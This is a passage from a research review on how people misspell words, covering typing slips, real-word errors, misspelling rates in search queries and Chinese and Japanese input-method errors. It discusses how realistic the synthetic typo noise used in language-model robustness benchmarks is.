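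Extra letters made up about half as large a share of errors on phones as on desktops. Perhaps a thumb on a touchscreen seldom registers as two keys, but the comparison is loose because the desktop figures include errors that people went on to correct and the phone figures don't. Phone software also introduces errors of its own. Among people who used some form of typing assistance, the software automatically changed 8% of words, supplied another 10% from a list of predictions and worked out 22% from a swipe across the keys. When it gets one of these words wrong, the result is usually a different word rather than a misspelled one, and no letter-level generator covers that kind of error.

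In finished text, missing letters are more prominent. They made up 34% of the errors in Pollock and Zamora's databases, and Yannakoudakis and Fawthrop found that misspellings were most often one letter shorter than the correct word. Hagiwara and Mita counted the characters that programmers added, removed or replaced when they corrected text on GitHub. In English, the two most frequent corrections were adding a missing "s" and adding a missing "e", followed by removing an extra "s" and an extra "e". Some of these will be corrections of grammar, such as a plural ending. No substitution made the top ten, but substitutions may still have been common overall, because they are spread over 650 possible pairs of letters. A uniform noise generator doesn't reproduce the concentration on "s" and "e", because it inserts "z" as often as "s".

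### Neighbouring keys and swapped letters

Grudin found that 58% of his typists' substitutions involved neighbouring keys. On a QWERTY keyboard, a letter has about four neighbouring letters on average, out of 25 possible replacements, so a generator that chooses replacements uniformly at random picks a neighbour about 17% of the time. A keyboard-adjacent generator always picks a neighbour, so it can't reproduce substitutions between distant keys, which make up about two in five human substitutions if Grudin's figure is typical.

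Some of the others come from elsewhere in the same word. Baba and Suzuki's participants often typed a letter too early, as in "puclic" for "public", where the final "c" displaced the "b". The two keys are not neighbours, so a keyboard-adjacent generator can't make this error, and a uniform one makes it only by chance. Grudin also found that, within pairs of neighbouring keys, typists were more likely to replace a rare letter with a common one than the reverse, even after he allowed for how often each letter occurs in English.

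Transpositions are thought to happen when one hand gets ahead of the other, as in "teh", where the left hand types "e" before the right hand types "h". Zhao and colleagues take this explanation from earlier literature, and their program swaps two letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them. This rule is probably too strict, because people also swap letters typed by the same hand. Of the four swaps Belinkov and Bisk give from their German data, "Diene" for "Deine" and "Bhan" for "Bahn" involve both hands, but in "Eltren" for "Eltern" and "nichst" for "nichts" the left hand types both letters. Four examples are too few to show how common each kind is.

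### Slips and errors of knowledge

The evidence about keys and hands applies to people who know how to spell the word. Sperduti and Moreo explain that linguists often reserve the word "mistake" for lapses of this sort, which come from tiredness or carelessness, and use "error" for those that come from not knowing the language well enough. Kukich makes a similar division for spelling and treats phonetic errors, in which the writer spells a word as it sounds, as a special class of knowledge errors. Her examples are "abiss" for "abyss" and "nacherly" for "naturally". The second is five edits from the correct spelling, so a generator that makes only one edit cannot produce it.

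Phonetic errors are common when people write by hand or write unfamiliar words. In Mitton's school essays, 44% of all spelling errors involved homophones, words that sound the same but are spelled differently. In another study in Kukich's survey, Van Berkel and De Smedt played recordings of 123 surnames to ten Dutch speakers, who wrote the names down. They got 38% of the spellings wrong, and every wrong spelling was a plausible rendering of the sound.

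Knowledge errors should also repeat. Someone who believes that "recieve" is correct will write it every time, whereas a slip in one sentence doesn't make the same slip much more likely in the next. A uniform generator chooses independently at each occurrence, so it may misspell "receive" in one sentence and not in the next. This could make synthetic noise easier for a model to handle in one respect, because the correct spelling sometimes appears elsewhere in the text, which it wouldn't if the writer didn't know it.

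It is often impossible to tell a typing slip from a knowledge error. "Recieve" is the standard example of a knowledge error, but Kukich notes that it could just as well come from striking two keys in the wrong order. Conijn, van Waes and van Zaanen, in *Typoo or orthographic error?*, argue that the finished text alone seldom shows which kind an error is, and that keystroke logs can help. Flor and colleagues chose not to guess at causes and recorded only what they could measure, such as edit distance and word length.

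This uncertainty affects a much-cited count by Belinkov and Bisk. They examined about 40 of their recorded German errors by hand and classed 34% as phonetic and 32% as omitted letters. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped keys and extra letters. They conclude that their synthetic noise did not directly cover the two most common kinds of natural error.

The sample has only 40 examples, so sampling error alone means the true share of phonetic errors in the data could be anywhere from about 20 to 50%. Some of the errors also came from people learning German, who presumably rely on sound more than native speakers do. The two categories overlap. Belinkov and Bisk list "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" as phonetic, although it is missing a letter, and "erfaren" for "erfahren" as an omission, although the missing "h" is silent. Their point about omissions is specific to their own programs, which only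 reordered or replaced letters. Uniform generators like those described above do delete letters, but they are no more likely to delete silent ones.

### What writers correct and what they leave

Besides the shift from wrong letters to missing ones, Baba and Suzuki found differences between corrected errors and common misspellings in which letters go wrong. Because some letters offer more opportunities for error, they divided the number of errors of each type by the number of chances to make it, such as the number of missing consonants by the number of all consonants.

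| Feature | Errors writers corrected while typing | Common misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Missing letter from a doubled pair ("tomorow") | No more likely than other missing letters | Much more likely |
| Wrong letter that looks like the right one ("yoqa" for "yoga") | No clear tendency | Very common |
| Vowels and consonants | Little difference between vowel and consonant mix-ups | Vowels mistaken for other vowels far more often |

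The right-hand column is the better guide to what a model receives, even though it comes from published lists. Yannakoudakis and Fawthrop found some of the same habits in their collection. Their rules for English misspellings include doubling a single consonant, writing a double consonant as a single one, and dropping the "h" after letters such as "c" and "g" ("tecniques", "agast").

A uniform generator is no more likely to substitute a look-alike letter than any other, and no more likely to drop a given letter because it is doubled. In these two respects, its errors are more like the ones writers catch than the ones they leave. Random noise may therefore imitate raw typing better than it imitates the text people send.

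### One misspelling under both distributions

A single word shows how much these preferences matter. "Apparent" has eight letters, and a common way to misspell it is "apparant". A uniform generator that has decided to make one edit to this word produces that misspelling only if it chooses substitution, then the "e", then an "a":

1/4 × 1/8 × 1/25 = 1/800, or about 0.13%

Kukich reports counts by Kernighan and colleagues, who searched 44 million words of news agency text for non-words with exactly one possible correction one edit away. They found just over 25,000. In 238 of these, or about 1 in 105, the writer had typed "a" instead of "e".

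The letter "e" makes up about one in eight letters of ordinary English, as it does in "apparent", so a uniform generator would also make this substitution in about 1 in 800 errors across the whole collection, or 31 times in 25,000. The news writers made it nearly eight times as often. A keyboard-adjacent generator would never make it, because the two keys are not neighbours.

The news counts combine all words, so they don't give the share of "apparant" among misspellings of "apparent". That share is probably well above 1 in 105, since people confuse "a" and "e" more easily in an unstressed ending than in a word like "bed".

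Belinkov and Bisk's error dictionaries also suggest that human errors are concentrated in a few misspellings of each word. One edit can turn "apparent" into 439 different strings, but the dictionaries contain on average only 2.5 to 2.7 misspellings for each listed word, even in French, where they cover more than 65,000 words. Larger samples of writing would add rarer misspellings, but they would have to add a great many to approach an even spread over hundreds of strings.

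### Which patterns hold outside English

The influence of sound on misspelling has the widest support, with evidence from the English essays, the Dutch surnames and the small German sample. Belinkov and Bisk also report that the errors corrected in their French Wikipedia data were mostly wrong accents, homophones and verb endings, and that the Czech learners' errors included confusion between similar consonants such as "z" and "s". The details differ by language because spelling systems represent sounds differently.

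Some of the English findings also hold in Baba and Suzuki's data on people typing Japanese in Roman letters. The overall mix of operations was similar, and participants again typed letters too early. But they mixed up vowels less often, which Baba and Suzuki attribute to Japanese having only five vowels, all spelled as they sound. They also often swapped letters that were not next to each other, as in "kotoro" for "tokoro". In 73% of these swaps the two syllables had the same vowel, so the typists may have been handling whole syllables as units. A generator that swaps only adjacent letters can't produce these errors. Substitutions may not be the most common corrected error in every language, since a study of people typing Chinese in Roman letters found mostly deletions.

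The counts that support the single-edit rule and the rarity of first-letter errors all come from English, as does the evidence on doubled letters, apart from a few German examples. The 58% figure for neighbouring keys comes from fourteen people copying magazine articles in the early 1980s. Kukich warns against applying such results from copying to conversation, where people have to think about what to say while they type.

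## How often search queries and chatbot prompts contain misspellings

Náplava and colleagues found that the amount of noise affected their models' scores far more than the mix of error types, so a test that closely copies the pattern of human errors can still give misleading results if it contains too many of them. Researchers often base their noise rate on web search, where the usual figure is that 10 to 15% of queries contain an error.

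### Where the 10 to 15% figure comes from

The estimate that roughly 10 to 15% of search engine queries contain errors goes back at least to Cucerzan and Brill's *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge* (2004), which cites no source for it and does not explain how the errors were counted. Cucerzan and Brill both worked at Microsoft. In December 2004, Microsoft's *How do you spell Levenshtein?* put the share at more than 10% and credited the two with helping to build the company's new spelling system, so it is hardly an independent estimate. A UC Irvine project page later attributed the 10 to 15% range to "analysis of Web search query logs" without naming the analysis. In 2021 Google wrote that one in ten queries is misspelled, also without giving a method.

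Cucerzan and Brill made their own count to test their spelling corrector. They drew 1,044 distinct queries at random from a daily log and had two annotators check them. The annotators corrected 180 (17.2%), which is above the range given elsewhere in the same paper.

One likely reason is that they counted each distinct query once, no matter how many people typed it. Cucerzan and Brill also list 18 spellings of "albert einstein" from a query log. People typed the standard spelling 4,834 times and the 17 others 793 times in total. The nonstandard spellings make up 14% of these searches but 94% of the distinct queries.

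*Comparative Analysis of Online Health Queries* (Jadhav, Andrews and colleagues, 2014) measured the same effect in searches that led people to the Mayo Clinic's health website between 2011 and 2013. Among distinct queries typed on computers, 31.8% contained a misspelling. The share fell to 12.5% when every repeat was counted. The second figure is the relevant one for a test of real use because it gives each search equal weight. It may be somewhat low, since the data included only the million most frequent queries for each month, and Google reports that many misspelled queries appear only once.

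### Queries that people have checked by hand

The largest hand-checked collection of English queries is the *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017*, by Hagen, Potthast and colleagues. It has 54,772 queries of three to ten words from a log that AOL released in 2006. Annotators recorded alternative spellings for 9,171 of them, or 16.7%, and *QSpell 250K* (Ye, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treats that as the share with errors. But the annotators often listed the original spelling among the acceptable ones. In *Query Spelling Correction using Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Lahmann (2024) found that 87.5% of the 21,909 queries in his test portion were acceptable as typed, leaving 12.5% clearly wrong.

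Search queries are mostly keywords, while people often write to chatbots in sentences. Zelch, Lahmann and Hagen (2024), in *Embedding-based Query Spelling Correction*, checked 200 queries from ANTIQUE, a collection of queries phrased as questions, and found 63 errors in 53 of them (26.5%). Of these errors, 19 involved special characters, mostly missing apostrophes ("don t") that software had probably removed before logging, and 13 were missing or extra spaces. The other 31 were wrong, missing, extra or swapped letters, the kind of error most noise generators make, so at most 15.5% of the questions contained one.

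| Queries | Share with an error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches (Cucerzan and Brill) | 17.2% | Distinct queries, checked by hand |
| AOL searches (Webis corpus) | 12.5% clearly wrong; 16.7% with alternative spellings | Checked by hand |
| Health searches on computers (Jadhav and colleagues) | 12.5% | All searches, checked against a dictionary |
| Questions in ANTIQUE (Zelch and colleagues) | 26.5%; at most 15.5% with letter errors | Checked by hand |
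| Turkish online shop (Oral and colleagues) | 14% | Company's own figure |
| Google searches | 10% | Company's own figure |

The Turkish figure comes from *Turkish Typo Correction for E-Commerce Search Engines*, by Oral, Mancuhan and colleagues (2024) at the retailer Hepsiburada. Of the misspellings they examined that had led to poor search results, nearly 60% were of types specific to Turkish, such as typing "c" for "ç", which a generator designed for English would not make.

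Other collections contain many more errors because their makers selected queries likely to contain them. About 51% of the queries in Ye and colleagues' Chinese-language collection are misspelled. Because errors are relatively rare in live traffic, they started with five million queries from a commercial search engine, discarded the most frequent ones and those rated most predictable by a language model, and annotated about 250,000 of the rest. The collection is useful for training a spelling corrector, but its error rate is not an estimate of how often people misspell queries.

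On balance, the old range holds up fairly well for web search, even though its original source gave no evidence for it.

### Converting a share of queries into a share of words

Benchmark noise rates are shares of words, and 10% of queries is a much lower error rate than 10% of words. The formula given earlier for the letters of a word also works for the words of a query. If each of *n* words has the same probability *p* of containing an error, independently of the others, the share of queries with at least one error is:

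q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rearranging gives the word rate:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n)

In Jadhav and colleagues' data, 12.5% of all searches on computers contained a misspelling, and the average search was 2.90 words long:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.125)^(1/2.90) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5% of words

Applied to Cucerzan and Brill's range, with three words per query, the same formula gives 3.5 to 5.3% of words.

These estimates are probably a little low because they assume that errors occur independently. Someone who is tired, in a hurry or unsure of English is likely to misspell several words in the same query, so a given share of faulty queries contains more errors than it would if errors were independent. The correction may be small for short texts, since the 53 faulty questions in ANTIQUE averaged only 1.2 errors each, even counting errors in apostrophes and spaces. The calculation also treats every query as average in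 length.

Length matters much more when the formula is turned around to predict how many prompts contain an error:

| Share of words with an error | 3-word query | 20-word prompt | 50-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 39% |
| 4.5% | 13% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% | 27% | 88% | 99% |
| 40% | 78% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If people misspelled words as often in chatbot prompts as in searches, most 20-word prompts would contain at least one error. Finding typos in most prompts would therefore not justify corrupting a large share of the words in test prompts.

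### The missing count for chatbots

None of these studies counted misspellings in chatbot prompts, either in large public collections of real conversations such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M or in messages to health or customer-service chatbots. Researchers who want a figure use one for search queries. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) motivate their test by saying that roughly 14% of health search queries contain typos, citing a 2004 paper on medical queries. At three words per query, that would be about 5% of words.

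The paper tests noise levels of 10%, 30% and 50%, which it describes as shares of characters in one place and of words in another. Either way, all three are well above the rate implied by the search figure. The program also changes 20 to 50% of the letters in each word it selects, far more than the single edit in most human typos.

People writing about their health may well make more spelling errors than others. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* cites earlier research in which patients misspelled medical terms significantly more often than clinicians did, and gives examples from patients' online posts such as "byopsi" and "methastasis". It also quotes "hooooooot flash", which a spell checker would count as an error even though the writer presumably stretched the word on purpose.

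Running a spell checker over a million prompts would give a badly wrong estimate of how many contain misspellings. Lahmann tried two common spell checkers on his test queries. Hunspell, which Firefox and LibreOffice use, turned 4,498 of the 19,164 acceptable queries into wrong ones, and pyspellchecker did the same to 9,114. Each also corrected a few hundred queries that were wrong. Counting every changed query as misspelled would give a share of at least 22% with Hunspell and 43% with pyspellchecker, when the true share was 12.5%.

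Most of the false alarms came from names, abbreviations and internet slang. In Zelch and colleagues' tests, the checkers changed "wifi" to "wife". Prompts contain the same kinds of words, as well as program code, where a checker may flag a correct variable name such as "usrCount". Text that mixes languages also causes false alarms. More than 12% of the queries in Ye and colleagues' collection combine Chinese and English, and a checker with only an English dictionary will flag most words of a Spanish sentence in an otherwise English prompt.

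A bigger dictionary would reduce the false alarms, but Cucerzan and Brill point out that it would also hide more of the real errors, because more misspellings would match a listed word, like "golf war" for "gulf war". Adding every frequent string to the dictionary doesn't work either, because people searched for the misspelling "britny spears" more often than for the correctly spelled "bayesian nets".

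Language models can use context, but older ones sometimes overcorrected. GPT-3.5 fixed far more of the errors in ANTIQUE than either spell checker, but Zelch and colleagues counted 42 incorrect changes, some of which added question marks or altered grammar. Current models may do much better, but someone would have to compare their counts with human ones before relying on them. Even people don't always agree. Cucerzan and Brill's two annotators agreed on 91.3% of queries, and they could only guess what a user meant by "gogle". They corrected it to "goggle", although "google" was just as plausible.

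### Autocorrect, dictation and pasted text

Misspelling rates in search queries may not apply to chatbot prompts, because the software people type into differs. Search engines suggest complete queries, and people who accept a suggestion type fewer letters themselves. Jadhav and colleagues think these suggestions and speech recognition may have reduced misspellings in their data. The share of searches with a misspelling was slightly lower on phones and tablets (12.1%) than on computers (12.5%), although Palin and colleagues' typing test found twice as many uncorrected errors on phones. A chatbot that offers no suggestions would lack some of this protection.

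Autocorrect removes many non-word errors before the user presses Send, but it occasionally inserts a wrong word. Dictation also produces few non-word errors, because a speech recognizer usually outputs real words. Its mistakes tend to be wrong words that are spelled correctly, so a count of non-word errors would miss most of them.

Pasted text lowers a prompt's average error rate without changing how accurately the user types. Suppose someone types a 20-word request above a pasted 300-word news article. At a rate of 4.5% of words, the request contains 0.9 errors on average. The article adds 0.15 at the 0.05% rate that Kukich reports for news agency copy. Only about 0.3% of the prompt's words contain errors, but most of the expected errors are in the request, which tells the model what to do. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, the typos are in the test item and the instructions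 are clean. A count of errors in real prompts would therefore have to report typed and pasted text separately.

### Real rates beside benchmark rates

For comparison, error rates in collections of corrected writing depend heavily on the writers. Among the ten collections that Náplava and colleagues used for their noise profiles, the rate was 4.7% for native English students and 6.6–11.7% for learners of English. For native speakers of Czech, it was 5.8% in school essays and 15.6% in web discussions.

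These figures include errors in grammar, punctuation, capitalization and word order, so the misspelling rates are lower. If 9 to 13% of the errors were in spelling, as in the learner essays that Hagiwara and Mita examined, the learners with an 11.7% error rate would have misspelled 1.1 to 1.5% of their words. The Czech web discussions are the closest of these collections to chat messages, but each missing accent counts as an error, and Czech users may leave out accents deliberately.

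| Text or test | Share of words with an error | Errors included |
|---|---|---|
| News agency copy (Kukich) | 0.05% | Non-word errors |
| Typed exam essays (Flor and colleagues) | 2.7% | Misspellings |
| Web searches (Cucerzan and Brill) | about 3.5–5.3%, converted | Misspellings |
| Health searches (Jadhav and colleagues) | about 4.5%, converted | Words not in a dictionary |
| Text-telephone conversations (Kukich) | about 6% | Non-word errors |
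| English native students (Náplava and colleagues) | 4.7% | All corrections |
| English learners (Náplava and colleagues) | 6.6–11.7% | All corrections |
| Czech web discussions (Náplava and colleagues) | 15.6% | All corrections |
| Benchmark by Zhu and colleagues | 5–30% | Synthetic character noise |
| Benchmarks with Zhao and colleagues' generator | up to 70% | Synthetic character noise |

*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* uses Zhao and colleagues' generator at settings of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, or roughly 10, 40 and 70 typos per hundred words. These rates are about 2, 9 and 16 times the 4.5% estimated for health searches. The lowest is plausible for a careless typist or a poor speller. None of the human writing in the table has an error rate close to the two higher settings, even when grammar and punctuation errors are included.

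For ordinary users, a noise rate of 2 to 6% of words is easier to defend, with 10% as a harder case. Higher rates have a practical advantage, because at 2% about two thirds of 20-word questions contain no error at all, and the gap between clean and noisy scores is then hard to tell from chance unless the benchmark is large. Researchers can measure at a higher rate and scale the result down. Náplava and colleagues found that relative performance fell roughly in a straight line as the share of edited tokens rose to 30%. If current chatbots behave the same way, the 9.3-point gap that Zhu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 with keyboard noise in 10% of words would shrink to about 4 points at 4.5%. Because the straight-line finding only covers rates up to 30%, it doesn't justify scaling down from 40 or 70%.

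## Errors that produce another valid word

A test with a realistic noise rate can still be unrealistic if its errors are of the wrong kind. Most random character edits produce non-words, but many of the spelling errors people make are real-word errors, such as "form" for "from".

In an example from *Spellcheckers*, "the teacher tort us" passes a dictionary check because "tort" is a legal term. Removing rare words from the dictionary would catch this error, but it would mostly add false alarms. Damerau and Mays found in 1989 that a rare word in a text is more likely to be correct than to be a misspelling.

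A real-word error also affects a language model's input differently, because the tokenizer doesn't break a common word like "form" into unfamiliar pieces. The model receives ordinary words in a sequence that may be odd ("a letter form my bank") or may make sense but mean something the writer didn't intend.

### How many single edits give another word

There are 237 possible single edits of the word "form":

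| Edit operation | Possible edits | Familiar words among the results |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 4 | for |
| Transposition | 3 | from |
| Substitution | 4 × 25 = 100 | dorm, norm, worm, farm, firm, foam, ford, fore, fork, fort |
| Insertion | 5 × 26 = 130 | forms, forum |

Four of the insertions duplicate others (adding an "f" before or after the first letter of "form" gives "fform"), which leaves 233 different strings. Only 14 of them (6%) are familiar words, and a few others are rare words such as "corm" and "fora".

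The uniform generator described earlier would produce these words more often than 6% of the time. It picks the operation first, so it chooses deletion or transposition in half of all cases, although only seven of the possible edits are of those types. Its chance of turning "form" into a familiar word is:

(1/4 + 1/3 + 10/100 + 2/130) ÷ 4 ≈ 17%

Peterson estimated in 1986 that between 2 and 16% of single-edit typos produce another word. Words differ in how many other words are one edit away. Few have as many as "form", while none of the 439 strings one edit away from "apparent" is a familiar word. Pedler and Mitton (2010), in *A large list of confusion sets for spellchecking assessed against a corpus*, describe an earlier spelling corrector that listed every dictionary word one edit away from each word in a text, typically finding two to five.

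### The share in human writing

The share of errors that produce another valid word is usually higher in human writing. Mitton (1987), in *Spelling checkers, spelling correctors and the misspellings of poor spellers*, found that 40% of the misspellings in the handwritten school essays he studied were dictionary words. Wing and Baddeley reported a share of about 30% in another collection of handwritten errors. Pedler and Mitton gathered text by dyslexic writers, much of it from online message boards and mailing lists, and 833 of its 2,653 errors (31%) were real words.

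| Writing | Real-word share of errors | What affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| Typed exam essays (Flor and colleagues) | 18% | Wrong inflections left out |
| Text by dyslexic writers (Pedler and Mitton) | 31% | Spell checkers may have created some errors |
| Handwritten school essays (Mitton) | 40% | No software involved |
| French Wikipedia corrections (Max and Wisniewski) | 51% | Some rewordings counted as errors |

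Some of the variation comes from how studies define a real-word error. Flor and colleagues left out wrong verb endings, articles and prepositions. They also had not yet asked their annotators to search exhaustively for real-word errors, so 18% is probably too low. But their dictionary contained so many names that "hince" for "hence" counted as a real-word error, because Hince is a surname. Atwell and Elliott, who included grammatical errors, found only 2 non-words among 50 errors by non-native writers.

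Spell checking raises the share of errors that are real words in the text people send. Suppose a writer makes 100 errors, 20 of them real words, and software removes 80% of the non-words. That leaves 16 non-words and 20 real words, so the real-word share rises from 20% to 56% even though the total number of errors falls.

The exam essays, which people typed without a spell checker, had about one real-word error in every 200 words, including wrongly split words such as "with out". If chatbot users made these errors at the same rate, about 9% of 20-word prompts would contain one.

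### How writers confuse words

Pedler and Mitton found 495 different pairs of intended and written words in their collection. Only 14% of the pairs were homophones, but these included the most frequent confusions, such as "there" for "their" and "to" for "too". Writers also confused short, common words that didn't sound alike. They used "to" and "an" each in place of five different words. In 20% of the pairs, they had written the wrong form of the right word, often by dropping an "-s", "-ed" or "-ing".

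In 63% of the pairs, the two words are one edit apart. A generator that makes one edit per word can't produce the other 37%, which include "there" for "their", the most frequent confusion. These writers were dyslexic, so the proportions may differ for other people, but Mitton had also found many wrong inflections in the school essays he studied.

Real-word errors are also more likely than non-word errors to involve the first letter. Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2013), in *Patterns of misspellings in L2 English*, report that the first letter was wrong in 11.9% of single-word real-word errors but only 2.5% of non-word errors. Pedler and Mitton report a similar 11% for real-word errors and attribute it largely to silent first letters, as in "now" for "know". The rule that people rarely get first letters wrong therefore applies mainly to non-word errors.

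A reader can recognize a real-word error only from its context, and sometimes the context contains errors too. A quarter of the real-word errors in Pedler and Mitton's collection had another error within two words. A test that puts one wrong word into an otherwise clean sentence is easier than text with errors so close together.

### Words that software inserts

Software turns some non-words into the wrong word. Pedler and Mitton describe such errors, called "Cupertinos". An old version of Microsoft Word didn't recognize "cooperation" and suggested "Cupertino", the Californian city, instead. Some writers accepted the suggestion, and the city's name ended up in official documents.

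Phone keyboards automatically change some valid words into others. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) describes how this happened in a keyboard they built at Google. The program scored possible words by how close the user's taps were to each key and how well each word fitted the words before it. It replaced the letters the user had tapped if the best candidate outscored them by some margin. A large margin leaves many typos in the text, while a small one makes the keyboard change correct words, such as "you're far" to "you're fat". The program therefore applied a penalty for changing a valid word.

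When people type by swiping a finger across the keys, nearly all errors are real-word errors, because the program normally outputs only words it knows. "Pit", "pot" and "put" all follow the same straight line on a QWERTY keyboard. In Ouyang and colleagues' test, the best version of the keyboard had a word error rate of 5.1% for tapping and 9.2% for swiping. They told participants to type quickly and not fix anything, so people who check their text would leave fewer errors.

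The tapping figure combines wrong autocorrections with typos that the keyboard failed to fix, so it doesn't show how often autocorrect inserts a wrong word. *Correcting the Autocorrect* (Shah and de Melo, 2020) states that autocorrection now causes many real-word errors but gives no rate. *Mining, analyzing, and modeling text written on mobile devices* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2019) mentions a collection of autocorrect failures taken from screenshots posted online. People post the spectacular failures, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

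In Palin and colleagues' phone test, autocorrect changed 8% of words for users of typing assistance. If one in twenty of those changes was wrong, which is only a rough guess, autocorrect would account for errors in 0.4% of all words, nearly as many as the exam writers got wrong without any software. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) might provide a better estimate, because its benchmark has a separate condition for typing with autocorrect on.

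### How well programs find the wrong word

Zesch (2012), in *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, built a test set of natural real-word errors. His program looked for sentences in which an editor had replaced exactly one word and a spell checker had not flagged the old one. It discarded changes to names, numbers and very common words such as "to". It also discarded changes between forms of the same word ("car" and "cars") or between words with closely related meanings, which were probably rewordings. Zesch then removed vandalism and false corrections by hand, including an edit that changed a beetle's "weight" to "wait". This left 466 English and 200 German errors.

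For comparison, he made 1,000 artificial errors in each language by replacing random words with similarly spelled ones. He tested two kinds of detector on both sets. A statistical detector judged each word by how often the three-word sequences containing it occur, and a meaning-based detector checked whether each word was related in meaning to nearby words. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Detector | English, artificial | English, natural | German, artificial | German, natural |
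|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Meaning-based | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Zesch concludes that artificial errors make statistical detectors look better than they are. In English, 387 of the 1,000 artificial errors replaced a singular with its plural or the reverse, as in "I bought a cars", where the neighbouring words reveal the error. In one of his harder natural examples, "vices" replaces "voices" at the end of a long sentence about sounds heard through a window.

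The comparison probably exaggerates how much artificial errors differ from human ones. Zesch's filters had removed singular-plural swaps from the natural set, although people often make them, as well as the very common words that people confuse most.

Shah and de Melo made a much larger set by imitating autocorrect. They added typos to product and film reviews, then had a spell checker replace each typo, usually with its highest-ranked wrong suggestion. A neural network trained on these errors detected such errors with an F1 of 0.84 to 0.94. But the same program produced both the training and test errors, and it corrupted 16 to 48% of the words, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would do on real text.

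Zesch's scores don't apply to current language models, which use far more than three words of context and can connect "voices" with "heard" earlier in the sentence. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text and Its Application* (2026) provides indirect evidence on recent models. It tests factual errors rather than typing errors, but these resemble the hardest real-word errors because the sentence still reads well. It reports that the models detected wrong digits and units well, but the best F1 for locating the wrong words was only 0.52. The models also did worse on 147 errors taken from published corrections than on synthetic ones.

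Average accuracy barely changed in Tran's test with easily confused words, perhaps partly because a model can answer correctly without noticing an error. The WikiTypo tests by Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues use older models and mix errors that produce real words with errors that produce non-words. On average, these models lost 4.4 to 6.5 points when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less than one point when sorting requests by purpose. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of errors in the longer sentence pairs. Some errors may also have changed the correct answer, because the relation between two sentences often depends on a single word.

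### When an error changes the right answer

Suppose a user writes, "I got a letter form my bank about a new card. Should I reply?" The grammar shows that "form" should be "from", so the error shouldn't affect the answer. If the model gives advice about filling in forms, it has failed to handle the error.

Suppose the original text is "The museum is now open on Mondays. Can I visit on Monday?" and a single substitution turns "now" into "not". The correct answer becomes no, and nothing in the new text suggests a mistake. A model that answers no has read the text correctly, but a test that keeps the original answer marks it wrong.

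Non-word errors can also leave the intended word unclear. "Tursday" is one edit away from both "Tuesday" and "Thursday". A model can at least detect the error and respond with a clarifying question, but a benchmark with fixed answers gives no credit for that response.

The clean-noisy gap therefore combines two kinds of loss:

gap = loss a careful reader could avoid + loss no reader could avoid

If typos changed or hid the right answer to 3% of the questions, even a perfect reader could lose about 3 points. If a model's score dropped by 9 points, only about 6 of those points would then reflect a weakness in the model.

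Few of the safeguards in these studies directly address errors that produce another valid word. Zhao and colleagues protect numbers, but other words can matter just as much. Náplava and colleagues restrict which errors their program can make inside the answer to a reading question, but they do so to keep word boundaries intact. The program can still change prefixes there, and their own example turns "bid" into "forbid", nearly its opposite. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' program picks words at random, so it can just as easily replace the word that determines the answer.

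Zesch checked the errors in his data by hand, and for some pairs the context didn't show which word was right. Researchers could adapt this check to question answering by giving the noisy questions to people who haven't seen the originals. If those people can't give the original answer, but others can when they see the clean question, the error has probably removed or changed something essential. A random sample would be enough to estimate how much of the gap comes from such questions.

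Researchers should report these questions separately instead of deleting them, because real users make such errors too. Someone who types "not" for "now" may get a useless answer even if the model correctly answers the question as typed.

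## Errors made with Chinese and Japanese input methods

Nearly every error in typed Chinese consists of valid characters, whereas only a minority of errors in typed English produce real words. An input method editor inserts only characters that exist, so users can't misspell a character, only choose the wrong one. Japanese works in much the same way, although stray letters sometimes end up in the text.

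### From keystrokes to characters

Chinese has thousands of characters, too many for a keyboard, so most people type the sound of a word in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Roman letters. The input method lists characters or words with that sound, and the user picks one. The list can be long because many characters sound alike. *Visually and Phonologically Similar Characters in Incorrect Chinese Words*, by Liu, Lai and colleagues, gives 420 pronunciations for Chinese characters. A standard Taiwanese set has 5,401 common characters, an average of about 13 for each pronunciation.

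People typing Chinese in pinyin can press every letter key correctly and still enter the wrong word, because they normally don't type tones. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people retype test questions for *READIN*, a Chinese benchmark with input errors. One question was about the maximum mileage (里程) of a car. Typing "licheng" brings up both 里程 and 历程, which means "course" or "process" and differs only in tone. One participant picked 历程, which changed the question to one about the car's maximum "course".

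Japanese text mixes kanji (characters of Chinese origin) with kana (signs for syllables), and typing it takes one more step. To write "participation", a user types "sanka", and the editor turns the letters into kana (さんか) and then offers kanji with that reading. The right choice is 参加, but 酸化, "oxidation", has the same reading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) also shows that if the user swaps the last two letters, "sanak" becomes 三亜k, which means nothing.

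| What went wrong | Keys pressed | Intended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong candidate, Chinese | licheng | 里程 (mileage) | 历程 (course) |
| Wrong candidate after typing only initials, Chinese | yjl | 要尽力 (must try hard) | 药剂量 (drug dose) |
| Swapped letters, Chinese | dire for dier | 第二 (second) | 地热 (geothermal) |
| Wrong candidate, Japanese | sanka | 参加 (participation) | 酸化 (oxidation) |
| Swapped letters, Japanese | sanak for sanka | 参加 (participation) | 三亜k (meaningless) |

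In the third row, swapped letters changed a question about Detroit's Second Baptist Church into one about something geothermal. The same slip in English produces "secnod", which still looks like "second".

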